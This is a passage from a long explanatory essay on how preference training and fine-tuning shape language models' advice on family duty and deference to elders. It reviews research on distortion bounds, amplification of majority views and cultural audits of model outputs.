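*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, settled much of that question in 2026. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second corrects the impression left by the first more than it rebuts it. It analyses a version of RLHF that caps the scores, and measures the mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. In a typical range of penalty strengths, the worst-case distortion is proportional to s times B, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch,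 it is at most a constant times s, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Both papers can be right, then, and the practical disagreement is over how large the mismatch usually is. This matters for the remedy of showing annotators deliberately varied answers, because those answers differ by design from what the starting model would write. The resulting mismatch is probably modest. If the starting model gives answer C 5% of the time and the developer makes C a quarter of all candidates, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is 1.6. A developer who borrows candidates from very different models could create a much larger mismatch, because the model in training might almost never produce some of those answers.

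"Decent" is also relative, since with s at 10, a distortion proportional to s could still mean losing most of the achievable value. These are worst cases, though, and losses are smaller in ordinary populations. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the Borda count usually picks the option with the highest average value, or comes close. But one of those analyses assumes that voters' values are independent of one another, and a shared norm violates that assumption.

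Nobody seems to have measured s for questions about family duty. It may be fairly low on everyday prompts, since people often contradict their own ratings. In that case little is lost, because the unavoidable distortion at s = 2 is only 1.3. People brought up to believe that a child must not abandon its parents probably choose much more consistently on that subject, which would mean a higher s and more unavoidable distortion.

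### When the best average leaves people out

The dispute is only about average value, and a minority can do badly even when the average is as high as possible. If the minority in the worked example shrinks to 5% of the pool, the mean value is 9.5 for A and 8.95 for B. A is now the best answer on average, so a reward model that prefers it has a distortion of exactly 1, even though the minority values A at zero.

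In this example, better estimates of average value would change the outcome only for minorities of between 11% and 32%. People who value deference to elders might make up that share of many annotator pools. Members of a small religious order wouldn't, so they would gain nothing even if developers replaced preference training with a perfect method of maximizing the average. The average also includes only the people who made the comparisons. If most users who ask about ageing parents come from families that expect the eldest to stay, the best answer for the annotators may be a poor one for those users.

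Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found the same thing with real ratings, though the ratings were of coffee. They took scores for four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and trained two systems to choose coffees for everyone. One was Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that uses win rates instead of fitting scores and has the best possible guarantee for the average. They then looked at the results for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children.

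Both systems served the population as a whole better than handing out the four coffees at random, but they served several groups worse. For each group, Brodkey and colleagues divided the value of its best mix of coffees by the value it actually received, so a higher ratio is worse. Averaged over many runs, the ratio for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.25 under the other system, and 1.12 under random coffee. A system that knew which groups a person belonged to reduced it to 1.08. The researchers had picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so a typical group would have lost less. Still, learning from everyone's choices can leave some people worse off than chance even when the choice is only about coffee, so good average results are weak evidence of how a model handles a small community's deepest obligations.

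Standard RLHF doesn't fully maximize average welfare either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how average welfare would change if a developer gave each source of training data slightly more weight. If the weights were already the best ones for average welfare, no such change would raise it. RLHF guarantees only that the gains and losses cancel out across all the sources, so giving some people's choices more weight might still raise average welfare.

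A developer could aim for something other than the highest average, such as the highest Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues discuss. Nash welfare multiplies people's values together instead of adding them, so it penalizes any answer that leaves somebody with very little. In the worked example, it would rule out A however small the minority was, because A is worth zero to them and that makes the whole product zero. A small change in that value can reverse the result. If the minority valued A at 1 instead of 0 and made up 3% of the pool, A would have the highest Nash welfare.

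The usual preference data doesn't show how strongly annotators hold their preferences. If everyone is indifferent between leaving and staying, their choices split evenly. The same split appears if half the annotators think leaving is unforgivable and the other half think staying is. With one comparison from each annotator, a developer cannot tell these two cases apart.

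## What models learn from an unbalanced pool

The scores matter to the eldest child only if training on them changes the model's advice. If its advice about parents was already set before preference training, a better annotator pool would make little difference.

Earlier work mostly showed that tuning changes whose views a model reflects. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that tuned models handled some English dialects and represented some countries' opinions better than others, though tuning also improved their abilities in several languages. Researchers have since tracked models through training to see when their positions form.

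### Most positions appear during fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues trained four small open models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

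The supervised fine-tuning used two public datasets, neither designed to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by another OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and this share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca left that share almost unchanged but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The models had largely copied their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

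In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussion. Bhatia and colleagues trace this pattern to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. An apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come partly from older preference training, in which different annotators judged a different model. Developers now commonly fine-tune on example answers from stronger models, so the effects of the two stages are hard to separate.

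### Why ordinary comparisons change so little

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models preference training with RLHF, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference. They used two standard datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people chose the better answers, and UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated the answers. With either dataset, the models mostly kept the positions they had learned in fine-tuning.

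The researchers call the changes minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 20 points under RLHF and 27 under SimPO.

Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers usually took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style. On this account, the lack of variety in candidate answers also affects what the model learns.

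To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a given value and the other opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answer always chosen and others with the opposing answer always chosen. On abortion, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support by 84 points in one version and its opposition by 90 points in the other. On immigration, the figures were 53 and 46. So preference training can change a model's positions considerably when the answers being compared differ in those positions.

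RLHF still had very little effect. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, opposition rose by only 8 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty did allow more change. But their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times higher for DPO than for RLHF. That may explain some of the difference between the methods.

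The topic closest to the eldest child's question was family and relationships, and its results are confusing. In one version of the data, the chosen answers defended traditional family structures and the rejected ones favoured more varied relationships and individual well-being. After DPO on this version, the Llama model's "oppose" share rose by 20 points, but its "support" share also rose by 18. In the smaller Qwen model, "support" rose by 21 points and "oppose" by only 5, apparently the opposite of what the data trained it to do. The confusion may come from the labels, because GPT-4o labelled each answer by whether it supported "family and relationship values", and an answer praising traditional families could easily count as support.

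### When the comparisons are about values

Bhatia and colleagues' artificial data had none of the disagreement found among real annotators. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the level of disagreement. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the majorities of two groups gave opposing answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

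For each pair of groups, the researchers built 11 training sets, with the share of answers from the first group's majority ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Half of the questions appeared in training, each in 25 wordings. The researchers held back the other half to test whether the models applied a group's outlook to new questions.

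They measured the result with two scores. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of questions on which the model gives the majority answer of group 1 and group 2. The agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

so 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. If p is group 1's share of the training answers, the amplification score is Agr − p when p is above one half, and p − Agr when it is below. A positive score means that the larger group has a bigger share of the model's answers than it had of the training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers that sides with Democrats 90% of the time has an amplification score of 0.2, or 20 points.

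The table shows amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. For the mixtures included, the highest possible average is 25.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
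| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, the majority's share grew in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but usually by less than the data did. The smaller lean probably reflects weaker learning rather than fairness to the minority, since a model that has only partly learned a group's outlook will often fail to predict its answer to a new question.

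### Why the majority's share grows

Part of the explanation is that Liu and colleagues recorded only the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that 70% of people would tell the eldest child to go and 30% would say stay. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will say "go" every time. An assistant that picks its words partly at random would still say "stay" fairly often.

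The researchers recalculated the scores from the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it, with the largest drop for fine-tuning alone. The recalculated scores can still overstate the effect. Suppose 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that faithfully learned a 70–30 mixture of their majority answers would say yes with probability 0.7. Because this is higher than either group's rate, the model would be scored as agreeing completely with group 1. Much of the amplification found for fine-tuning could therefore come from the measurement.

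DPO really can make a model more lopsided than its data, and the formulas for preference training show why. If a share p of the comparisons favours answer y₁ over y₂, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(p/(1−p)). The ideal solution divides this gap by β, the strength of the penalty, before turning it into probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

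Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, a common value, which raises the odds in the data to the tenth power. If a model starts out giving both answers equally often and 70% of the comparisons favour A, the ideal solution gives A about 4,800 times as often as C. Actual training stops well short of this but still shifts the model towards A. Under DPO, a 70–30 split counts as evidence that A is the better answer, and at this β even weak evidence is enough for the ideal solution to give A almost every time.

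GRPO amplified less, especially after DPO. It trains a model by comparing the rewards of several answers the model produces, so the model learns nothing when the answers are all the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO had left the models too confident to produce varied answers. The low figure for DPO followed by GRPO may therefore mean mainly that GRPO had little effect.

Reasoning affected the results more than any choice of model. In a second set of experiments, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then roughly matched the mixture in the training data, so if a group supplied 30% of the training answers, about 30% of the model's answers matched that group's. One plausible explanation is that the details of each question steer the reasoning towards one side or the other, whereas a model that answers directly defaults to the more common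 side. For the eldest child, this could mean that the model still chooses C in some replies. However, the reasoning in the training examples came from GPT-5.4, which argued for whichever answer the researchers specified, and ordinary preference data doesn't include equally good arguments for the minority's answers.

### Why an early leaning is hard to undo

A developer who finds that a model leans too far one way might train it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tried this with 11 versions of the Llama model, whose initial agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. For every version, a second round of fine-tuning on a mixture somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic brought the model to an even split.

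With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they began, as the equation above predicts. DPO learns how to adjust the starting model. When comparisons are evenly split, p is one half, so the last factor equals 1 and the starting odds don't change. If a model begins by giving A 1,000 times as often as C, about 67% of the comparisons would have to favour C for the ideal solution to give both equally often. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the starting odds in this way, because it trains the model to reproduce the mixture of answers itself.

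Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were even harder to correct. When GRPO came last, four of the 11 Llama versions did not reach an even split under any mixture, and neither did eight of the 11 versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The first stage also affected how readily a model changed its answers when instructed. Liu and colleagues told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among Llama models with two training stages, those that had stayed neutral throughout switched sides on 58% of the relevant questions, compared with 2% for those that had leaned Republican throughout and 14% for those that had leaned Democratic throughout. If this carries over to family duty, a user who asks for advice based on her own community's norms may get less of that advice from a model that was trained early on to take a firm position.

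### Leanings passed from model to model

Liu and colleagues also used trained models as teachers for smaller ones. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: puzzles about what a word refers to, exam questions, and school mathematics problems. None of the questions called for opinions about the groups. They then fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers and compared pairs whose teachers had opposite leanings.

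The students' agreement scores differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every training sequence, question set (including the mathematics problems), pair of groups and student model. Teachers trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with fine-tuning and then DPO passed on the least. So a developer who trains a model on example answers from another company's model may also give it some of the views of that company's annotators, even after removing every question about parents.

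### How the two results fit together

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changes a model's values little, while Liu and colleagues found that it can exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Both findings can be true because the studies used different comparisons. In ordinary preference data, the two answers being compared mostly share values, so the value signal is weak and the model keeps its earlier positions. Liu and colleagues compared only opposing opinions, so the signal was strong and the larger group gained most.

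A minority norm can therefore stay rare because the comparisons omit it, or become rarer because most annotators reject it, and fixing one problem may make the other worse. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the eldest child with C 5% of the time and A otherwise. If the comparisons never involve C, its share may well stay near 5%. If the developer puts C beside A and 80% of the pool prefers A, the ideal solution for DPO with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds against C by about a million. Zhang and colleagues' varied candidates taught traditional values so well partly because their simulated annotators all preferred those values. With a mixed pool, the same candidates could teach the model to avoid them.

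This probably doesn't apply to every method. Bhatia and colleagues' version of RLHF had little effect even when the data was unanimous. Liu and colleagues did not test RLHF with a reward model trained on comparisons, and their smallest minority supplied 10% of the answers, far more than a small religious order would. Still, variety among the candidates seems to help a minority norm only if the developer also changes who chooses or how the choices count.

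### What tuning has done to released models

Companies' finished models have also changed in different directions. For *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a large set of social situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. For instance, a guest in India might want to eat while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

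Borah and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions. Tuning moved Llama strongly towards personal preference and Qwen slightly so. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom, Mistral most of all. They suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the user's wishes, while training for respectful behaviour may favour norms. They base this on the companies' brief public descriptions, which do not include what the annotators preferred. The comparison also covers all of the tuning at once, so it cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

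Testing pretrained models this way also has a problem. When Liu and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three pretrained models, including a version of Llama that Borah and colleagues also used, the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Borah and colleagues shuffled their options, so a model that nearly always picked the first one would seem to allow personal preferences about half the time. Tuning that only stopped the model from doing this could then look like a change in values. The differences between the tuned models are firmer evidence that modern tuning does not push every model towards individual choice.

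### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models give a more direct view of what models learn from preference data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions. It then converted each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

The choice of reward model mostly determined how closely the scores matched people's opinions. But the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked fairly high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

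That result would be surprising if reward models simply absorbed the opinions of young, university-educated annotators. The conversion of scores into percentages may explain part of it. A reward model that gives every option nearly the same score appears evenly divided, so it will match any group whose members disagree a lot, whatever they believe. A group united by a strong conviction would look badly represented. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models favour Southern opinions, though it suggests that they poorly reflect groups with firm shared views.

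Elle also tried telling the seven reward models whose opinion to represent, for example by adding a short description of the person before the question. A score can in principle vary with the prompt, but this had very small effects, and most models matched a group better without the description. However, the descriptions gave traits such as age and religion rather than the details of a family's situation. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may respond better.

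## What trained models advise about parents and elders

The eldest child's letter is one of ten dilemmas that Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata wrote for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* In others, a student is failing a degree that their parents borrowed money to pay for, a newly married woman faces pressure to give up her career, and an employee is certain that a manager has made a harmful decision. Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if they came from people in ten countries. The American versions were in plain English. For the other nine countries, each model received every dilemma three times: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This produced 840 replies.

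Two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and compared the result with the country's mean answer to one World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same range. Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

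The gap varied widely by subject. It was largest for the woman's career (+1.85) and an arranged marriage (about +1.8). In the manager case, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers predicted (−0.26). The models usually advised caution, even though the employee claimed to know a better approach.

### Country by country

Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82) as the countries with the largest gaps, and concludes that the models err most where people are least individualist. The audit's detailed results don't quite support this. The table gives rounded averages of those results over all ten dilemmas.

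| Country | Survey anchor | Advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil had larger gaps than India. The advice was also more individualist than the American and German survey answers, so calling the pattern Western is slightly misleading. Indian users received the least individualist advice, with an average score almost exactly at the balanced midpoint.

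The models clearly responded to information about the user. The most direct evidence comes from Nigeria, where the local-language letter was in English and identical to the American one. Replies to this letter scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, but the Nigerian score fell to about 3.8 when the letter included "I am from Nigeria". An eldest child who mentions where they are from may therefore get noticeably different advice from one who doesn't.

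Language had a smaller effect. When the letter already named the country, translating it from English into the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, with no clear change in GPT-5.4's. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have lost some of what "family duty" implies in Hindi or Korean.

### What the gap can show

These comparisons between replies are more reliable than the gap itself, because they don't depend on the anchors. Several anchors are exactly 1 or 5. According to the audit, this means the country's mean was at the end of the question's scale, which could happen only if everyone surveyed there gave the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the rescaling stretched the differences between countries to fill the range. If so, an anchor of 5 would mean only that a country was the most individualist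 of those compared, and subtracting it from a judge's rating would mix two scales.

This could explain the result for Japan. Jeripity Venkata attributes it to outdated stereotypes of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, which is possible. But advice for Japanese users scored about the same as advice for Chinese users, and Japan stands out for its high anchors. Four of the ten are 5, the highest rating a judge can give, so the advice on those dilemmas could not be rated too individualist. Japan's other six anchors average 3.5, close to the advice's overall score of 3.7. The result held when Jeripity Venkata removed the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but two dilemmas with an anchor of 5 remained.

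The survey questions are also poor substitutes for the norms in the dilemmas. The audit uses the same question, labeled "obedience", for the eldest child's dilemma and for one about reporting a relative's wrongdoing to the authorities. But the eldest child's problem is largely about care, and obedience is closer to deference. As a check, Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the survey questions. GPT-4o could choose only among the same five questions, and its choices differed from the audit's for three of the ten dilemmas.

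The judges are another weak point. No human rated any of the replies, and the two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.575, so they tended to agree about which replies were more individualist but often differed on particular ones. Averaging their ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that both judges share. Even a high correlation wouldn't rule out such a bias, because two judges can rank replies identically while both rating everything a point too high.

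The audit is therefore fair evidence that these three models tend to favour personal choice, especially in marriage, but weak evidence of how far their advice differs from what people in any one country believe.

### The eldest child's letter

Eight of the ten dilemmas, including the eldest child's, had gaps reliably above zero. The audit shows the exact size of the eldest child's gap only in a chart, but the published averages give a rough idea of it. They imply an average gap of about +0.56 for the five dilemmas, including the eldest child's, that remain after excluding the three on marriage and career, which had the largest gaps, and the two without a reliable individualist gap.

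The anchors for this dilemma average about 3.3, so the advice must have scored higher. If the gap between them was typical of the five dilemmas, the advice scored about 3.8, roughly midway between balanced and strongly individualist.

That score could come from replies like B, which lean towards going, or from a mixture of replies like A and B. It is very unlikely that most of the replies were like C. But the audit doesn't report how often the models recommended each course, and each model answered each version of the letter only once.

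DeepSeek-V3 also rated the replies separately for autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation. They averaged about 4.6 for autonomy and 2.77 for family orientation. Jeripity Venkata takes the 2.77 to mean that the models gave family obligations too little weight, but the judges' instructions defined 1 as collectivist and 5 as individualist for every rating. By that definition, 2.77 would mean that the replies leaned slightly towards the family. The family rating, which is the closest to the eldest child's problem, is therefore too ambiguous to use.

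An individualism score also doesn't measure whether the advice is practical. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a test of AI support for caregivers, counts "hire respite care" as a cultural failure when it assumes money the caregiver may not have. Answer B could easily fail in the same way.

Models look less individualist when compared with people who give advice online. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' relationship advice with that of an online community. Community members told people plainly that they could leave a partner. The models tended to say what the person deserved, such as a partner who respected them, and to encourage them to consider the partner's point of view. They also used sympathetic phrases more than 100 times as often as the community did.

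If this carries over to family advice, a model might tell the eldest child that they deserve a life of their own without telling them to take the job. A judge could reasonably rate that reply as individualist, even though it leaves the decision open. The online community is no more neutral than a survey as a standard, because people who answer strangers' questions about bad relationships may be unusually ready to recommend leaving.

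### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model might seldom recommend staying because it hasn't learned that many people believe in a duty to stay, or because it has learned this but gives the duty little weight. More data about the norm would help in the first case but might not in the second.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and its severity varies. The frauds, for example, range from adding $20 to an expense claim to taking $20,000 from a travel budget. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered three questions about each of 432 descriptions, for a total of 1,296 prompts: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and "Do you report it?"

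On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting the culprit was right and when asked whether they would do it. When asked whether people would report the culprit, they answered yes only about half the time, and less often the closer the culprit was to the witness. In a case where the witness's best friend committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because friendship shouldn't outweigh responsibility, then predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

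The models' decisions followed their moral judgments rather than their predictions about people. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a prediction of what people will do describes their behaviour, not their norms. People sometimes protect a guilty brother while believing they ought to report him. The researchers did not ask the models whether people think it right to protect a relative. They point out that in some traditions duties depend on role and relationship, so a model that always gives loyalty little weight may be consistent but culturally selective.

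The prompts' wording may also have weakened the influence of family ties. The culprit is "their parent", meaning the witness's parent, but the last question is about what "you" would do, so a model could reasonably answer as if it had no relationship with the culprit.

It is also unclear how accurate the predictions were. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions correlated strongly with their answers. But the study describes these people as deciding whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

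Reporting a crime also differs from the eldest child's choice in that the crime has a victim, which gives the witness a strong reason to override loyalty. Nobody has a comparable claim that the child should go abroad, so a model that advises reporting a relative for burglary might still tell the child to stay.

Models seem fairly consistent in which morally relevant features they identify. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list these features for 1,000 short cases, which covered themes including loyalty and authority. The researchers then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories. The lists often changed in length, but their meaning stayed much the same. If a model lists the parents' frailty and the child's position as the eldest, it will probably still do so when a long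 letter adds extra detail. But the test compares each model only with itself, so a model that consistently omitted birth order would pass.

### When the person affected is close

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests how much a relationship affects models' decisions about whether to break a moral rule. In one case, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers varied such cases by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing the strangers with someone close, such as "your family". They gave the cases to 22 models and gave 20 of the cases to 132 people.

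The table shows how much each change raised the share of choices that broke the rule. The figures for models are averages calculated from the study's results by type of model.

| Change to the case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences spelled out | 8.3 points | about 10 points |
| Suffering described | 10.5 points | about 6 points |
| Someone close affected | 12.2 points | about 5 points |

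People's answers changed most when someone close was affected, while most models' answers changed most when the prompt spelled out the consequences. This suggests that many models give too little weight to personal ties. A model would do this if it treated the eldest child's parents as simply two people who need care.

The human side of this comparison is uncertain. The confidence intervals for the three human results overlap considerably, running from 5 to 19 points for closeness and from 4 to 13 for consequences, so the order could easily change in a larger survey. The models' averages also come from 108 cases, rather than the 20 that people saw. The participants were 86% European and 71% under 35. The researchers told them to go with their gut feeling, and suggest that this may have favoured closeness over consequences, which people tend to weigh more deliberately.

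Some models came near the human figure. The two largest models of known size, both from DeepSeek, shifted by 10.7 points when someone close was affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers depended more on suffering and closeness than on consequences. Averages over 22 models, many of them small and old, can therefore misrepresent the assistant an eldest child would use.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a model can react weakly to closeness even when it has a representation of it. The researchers recorded a small Llama model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person affected was close. They averaged the difference in activity within each pair, then added or subtracted this average while the model answered new cases. Adding it strengthened the model's reaction to closeness, and subtracting it weakened the reaction. The model therefore already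 contained a usable representation of closeness, and the strength of its influence could be adjusted separately. The adjustment lowered scores on general tests of ability by one to three percentage points.

### Tests of deference

The hostage and crime cases are about partiality (favouring people close to you), not deference. A clear test of deference would have a competent parent ask for something their adult child considers unwise, then vary who is asking. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

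The nearest example is a single case in *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules with dilemmas in which two rules conflict. One dilemma sets a child's preferences against parental authority. GPT-4o and the Llama, Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models chose the child's preferences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose parental authority. Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, so a model's country of origin predicts its choice poorly here. *C-VARC* warns against inferring a model's general outlook from one example, and a model that sided with parents in this dilemma might not do so in another. At least two models disagreed on 65% of the 10,998 dilemmas.

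*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can help people who already accept a duty. It simulates conversations with users from 58 communities in East and Southeast Asia, and its seven subject areas include hierarchy and ritual. In one conversation, a woman in Singapore has to hold rites for her dead mother in a small flat while working night shifts. The model succeeds if it gives her a short schedule that fits around work and suggests whom she could ask for help. It fails if it tells her to neglect her duties without a plan or to lie to her employer.

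Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models. GPT-5 mini played the user and judged each conversation using a hidden list of taboos and safety rules. The tested model saw only what the user typed and had to infer the relevant customs from that. On average, the models broke no rule on the list in 81% of conversations, ranging from 68% for Mistral Small to 91% for GPT-5.4.

These results are fairly encouraging about practical help, though they are uneven within countries. GPT-5 mini scored highest overall for quality of assistance but did somewhat worse with users from groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia.

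GPT-5 mini's top score calls for some caution because the model was judging its own conversations. To check the judge, Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 other conversations, in which the assistant had seen the hidden information. The judge came within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time, but a one-point difference on a five-point scale can still be a real disagreement. The overall scores also combine all seven subject areas, so they don't show how well models handle the subject of elders in particular.

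The Singapore case has a deeper limit as evidence about deference, because the woman has already decided to honour her mother and the model only has to help her do it. The eldest child is asking whether to stay at all. A model could be excellent at helping people arrange funeral rites and still rarely tell anyone that a duty should determine what they do.

### Speaking respectfully

Many languages mark deference in their grammar or vocabulary, which makes it easier to test. A Javanese speaker uses a formal register with parents and bosses, in which "me" is *kula*, and a casual one with friends, in which it is *aku*. *LoraxBench* (2025) includes tasks in both registers for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) examines honorifics in Hindi and Bengali, and reports that nobody had previously studied models' use of honorifics systematically across languages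 or cultures. *We Politely Insist* (2025) covers *taarof*, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals, in which a person is expected, for example, to insist on paying the bill, especially if they have the higher status.

These tests measure whether a model can write respectfully, not whether it gives an elder's judgment any weight. A model could write flawless formal Javanese and still ignore the parents' judgment when it tells the eldest child to take the job. The skill still matters to families, because the child may ask for help writing to the parents, and a letter in the wrong register could offend them whatever it says.

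Models may also be poor judges of honorifics. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, compared models' and people's judgments of which Korean speech level a reply used. Models alone agreed with people 69% of the time. Adding rules that check word endings raised agreement to 94%, with the largest improvement for the deferential form, which models had confused with an ordinary polite one. An AI judge with the same weakness could not reliably reward deferential language in preference training, even if its written principles required it to.

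### What produced the pattern

None of these studies shows that annotators caused the advice it found. Jeripity Venkata suggests three possible causes of the individualist leaning: English-language text from the web, annotators from individualist societies, and feedback from users who like such advice. The audit doesn't test any of them, and InstructGPT's pool of annotators did not fit the second.

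Claude and GPT-5.4 have nearly identical average gaps, which Jeripity Venkata takes as a sign of shared influences on their training. The similarity could come from shared web text, similar instructions to annotators, or training on similar example answers. Other comparisons suggest that tuning matters but don't isolate the annotators' influence. In the study of hostages and other hard cases, for instance, three models built on the same pretrained Mistral model responded differently to context, but they differed in their example answers and training methods as well as their preference data.

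Nobody seems to have isolated the annotators' effect on a model's advice. To do so, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same prompts and candidate answers, with choices made by two different pools of annotators, and then give both copies the eldest child's letter.

The evidence is also going out of date quickly. The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, date from March and April 2026, and there seem to be no comparable results yet for models released late that year.

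## Training methods meant to keep minority norms

Researchers have proposed changes to nearly every stage of preference training to keep the norms of small groups. The invented pool of annotators used earlier helps compare these proposals. In that pool, 80% of annotators value answers A, B and C at 10, 9 and 7, and the other 20% value them at 0, 8 and 10. Ordinary training gives A the highest score, although B has the highest average value.

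### Recruiting and weighting annotators differently

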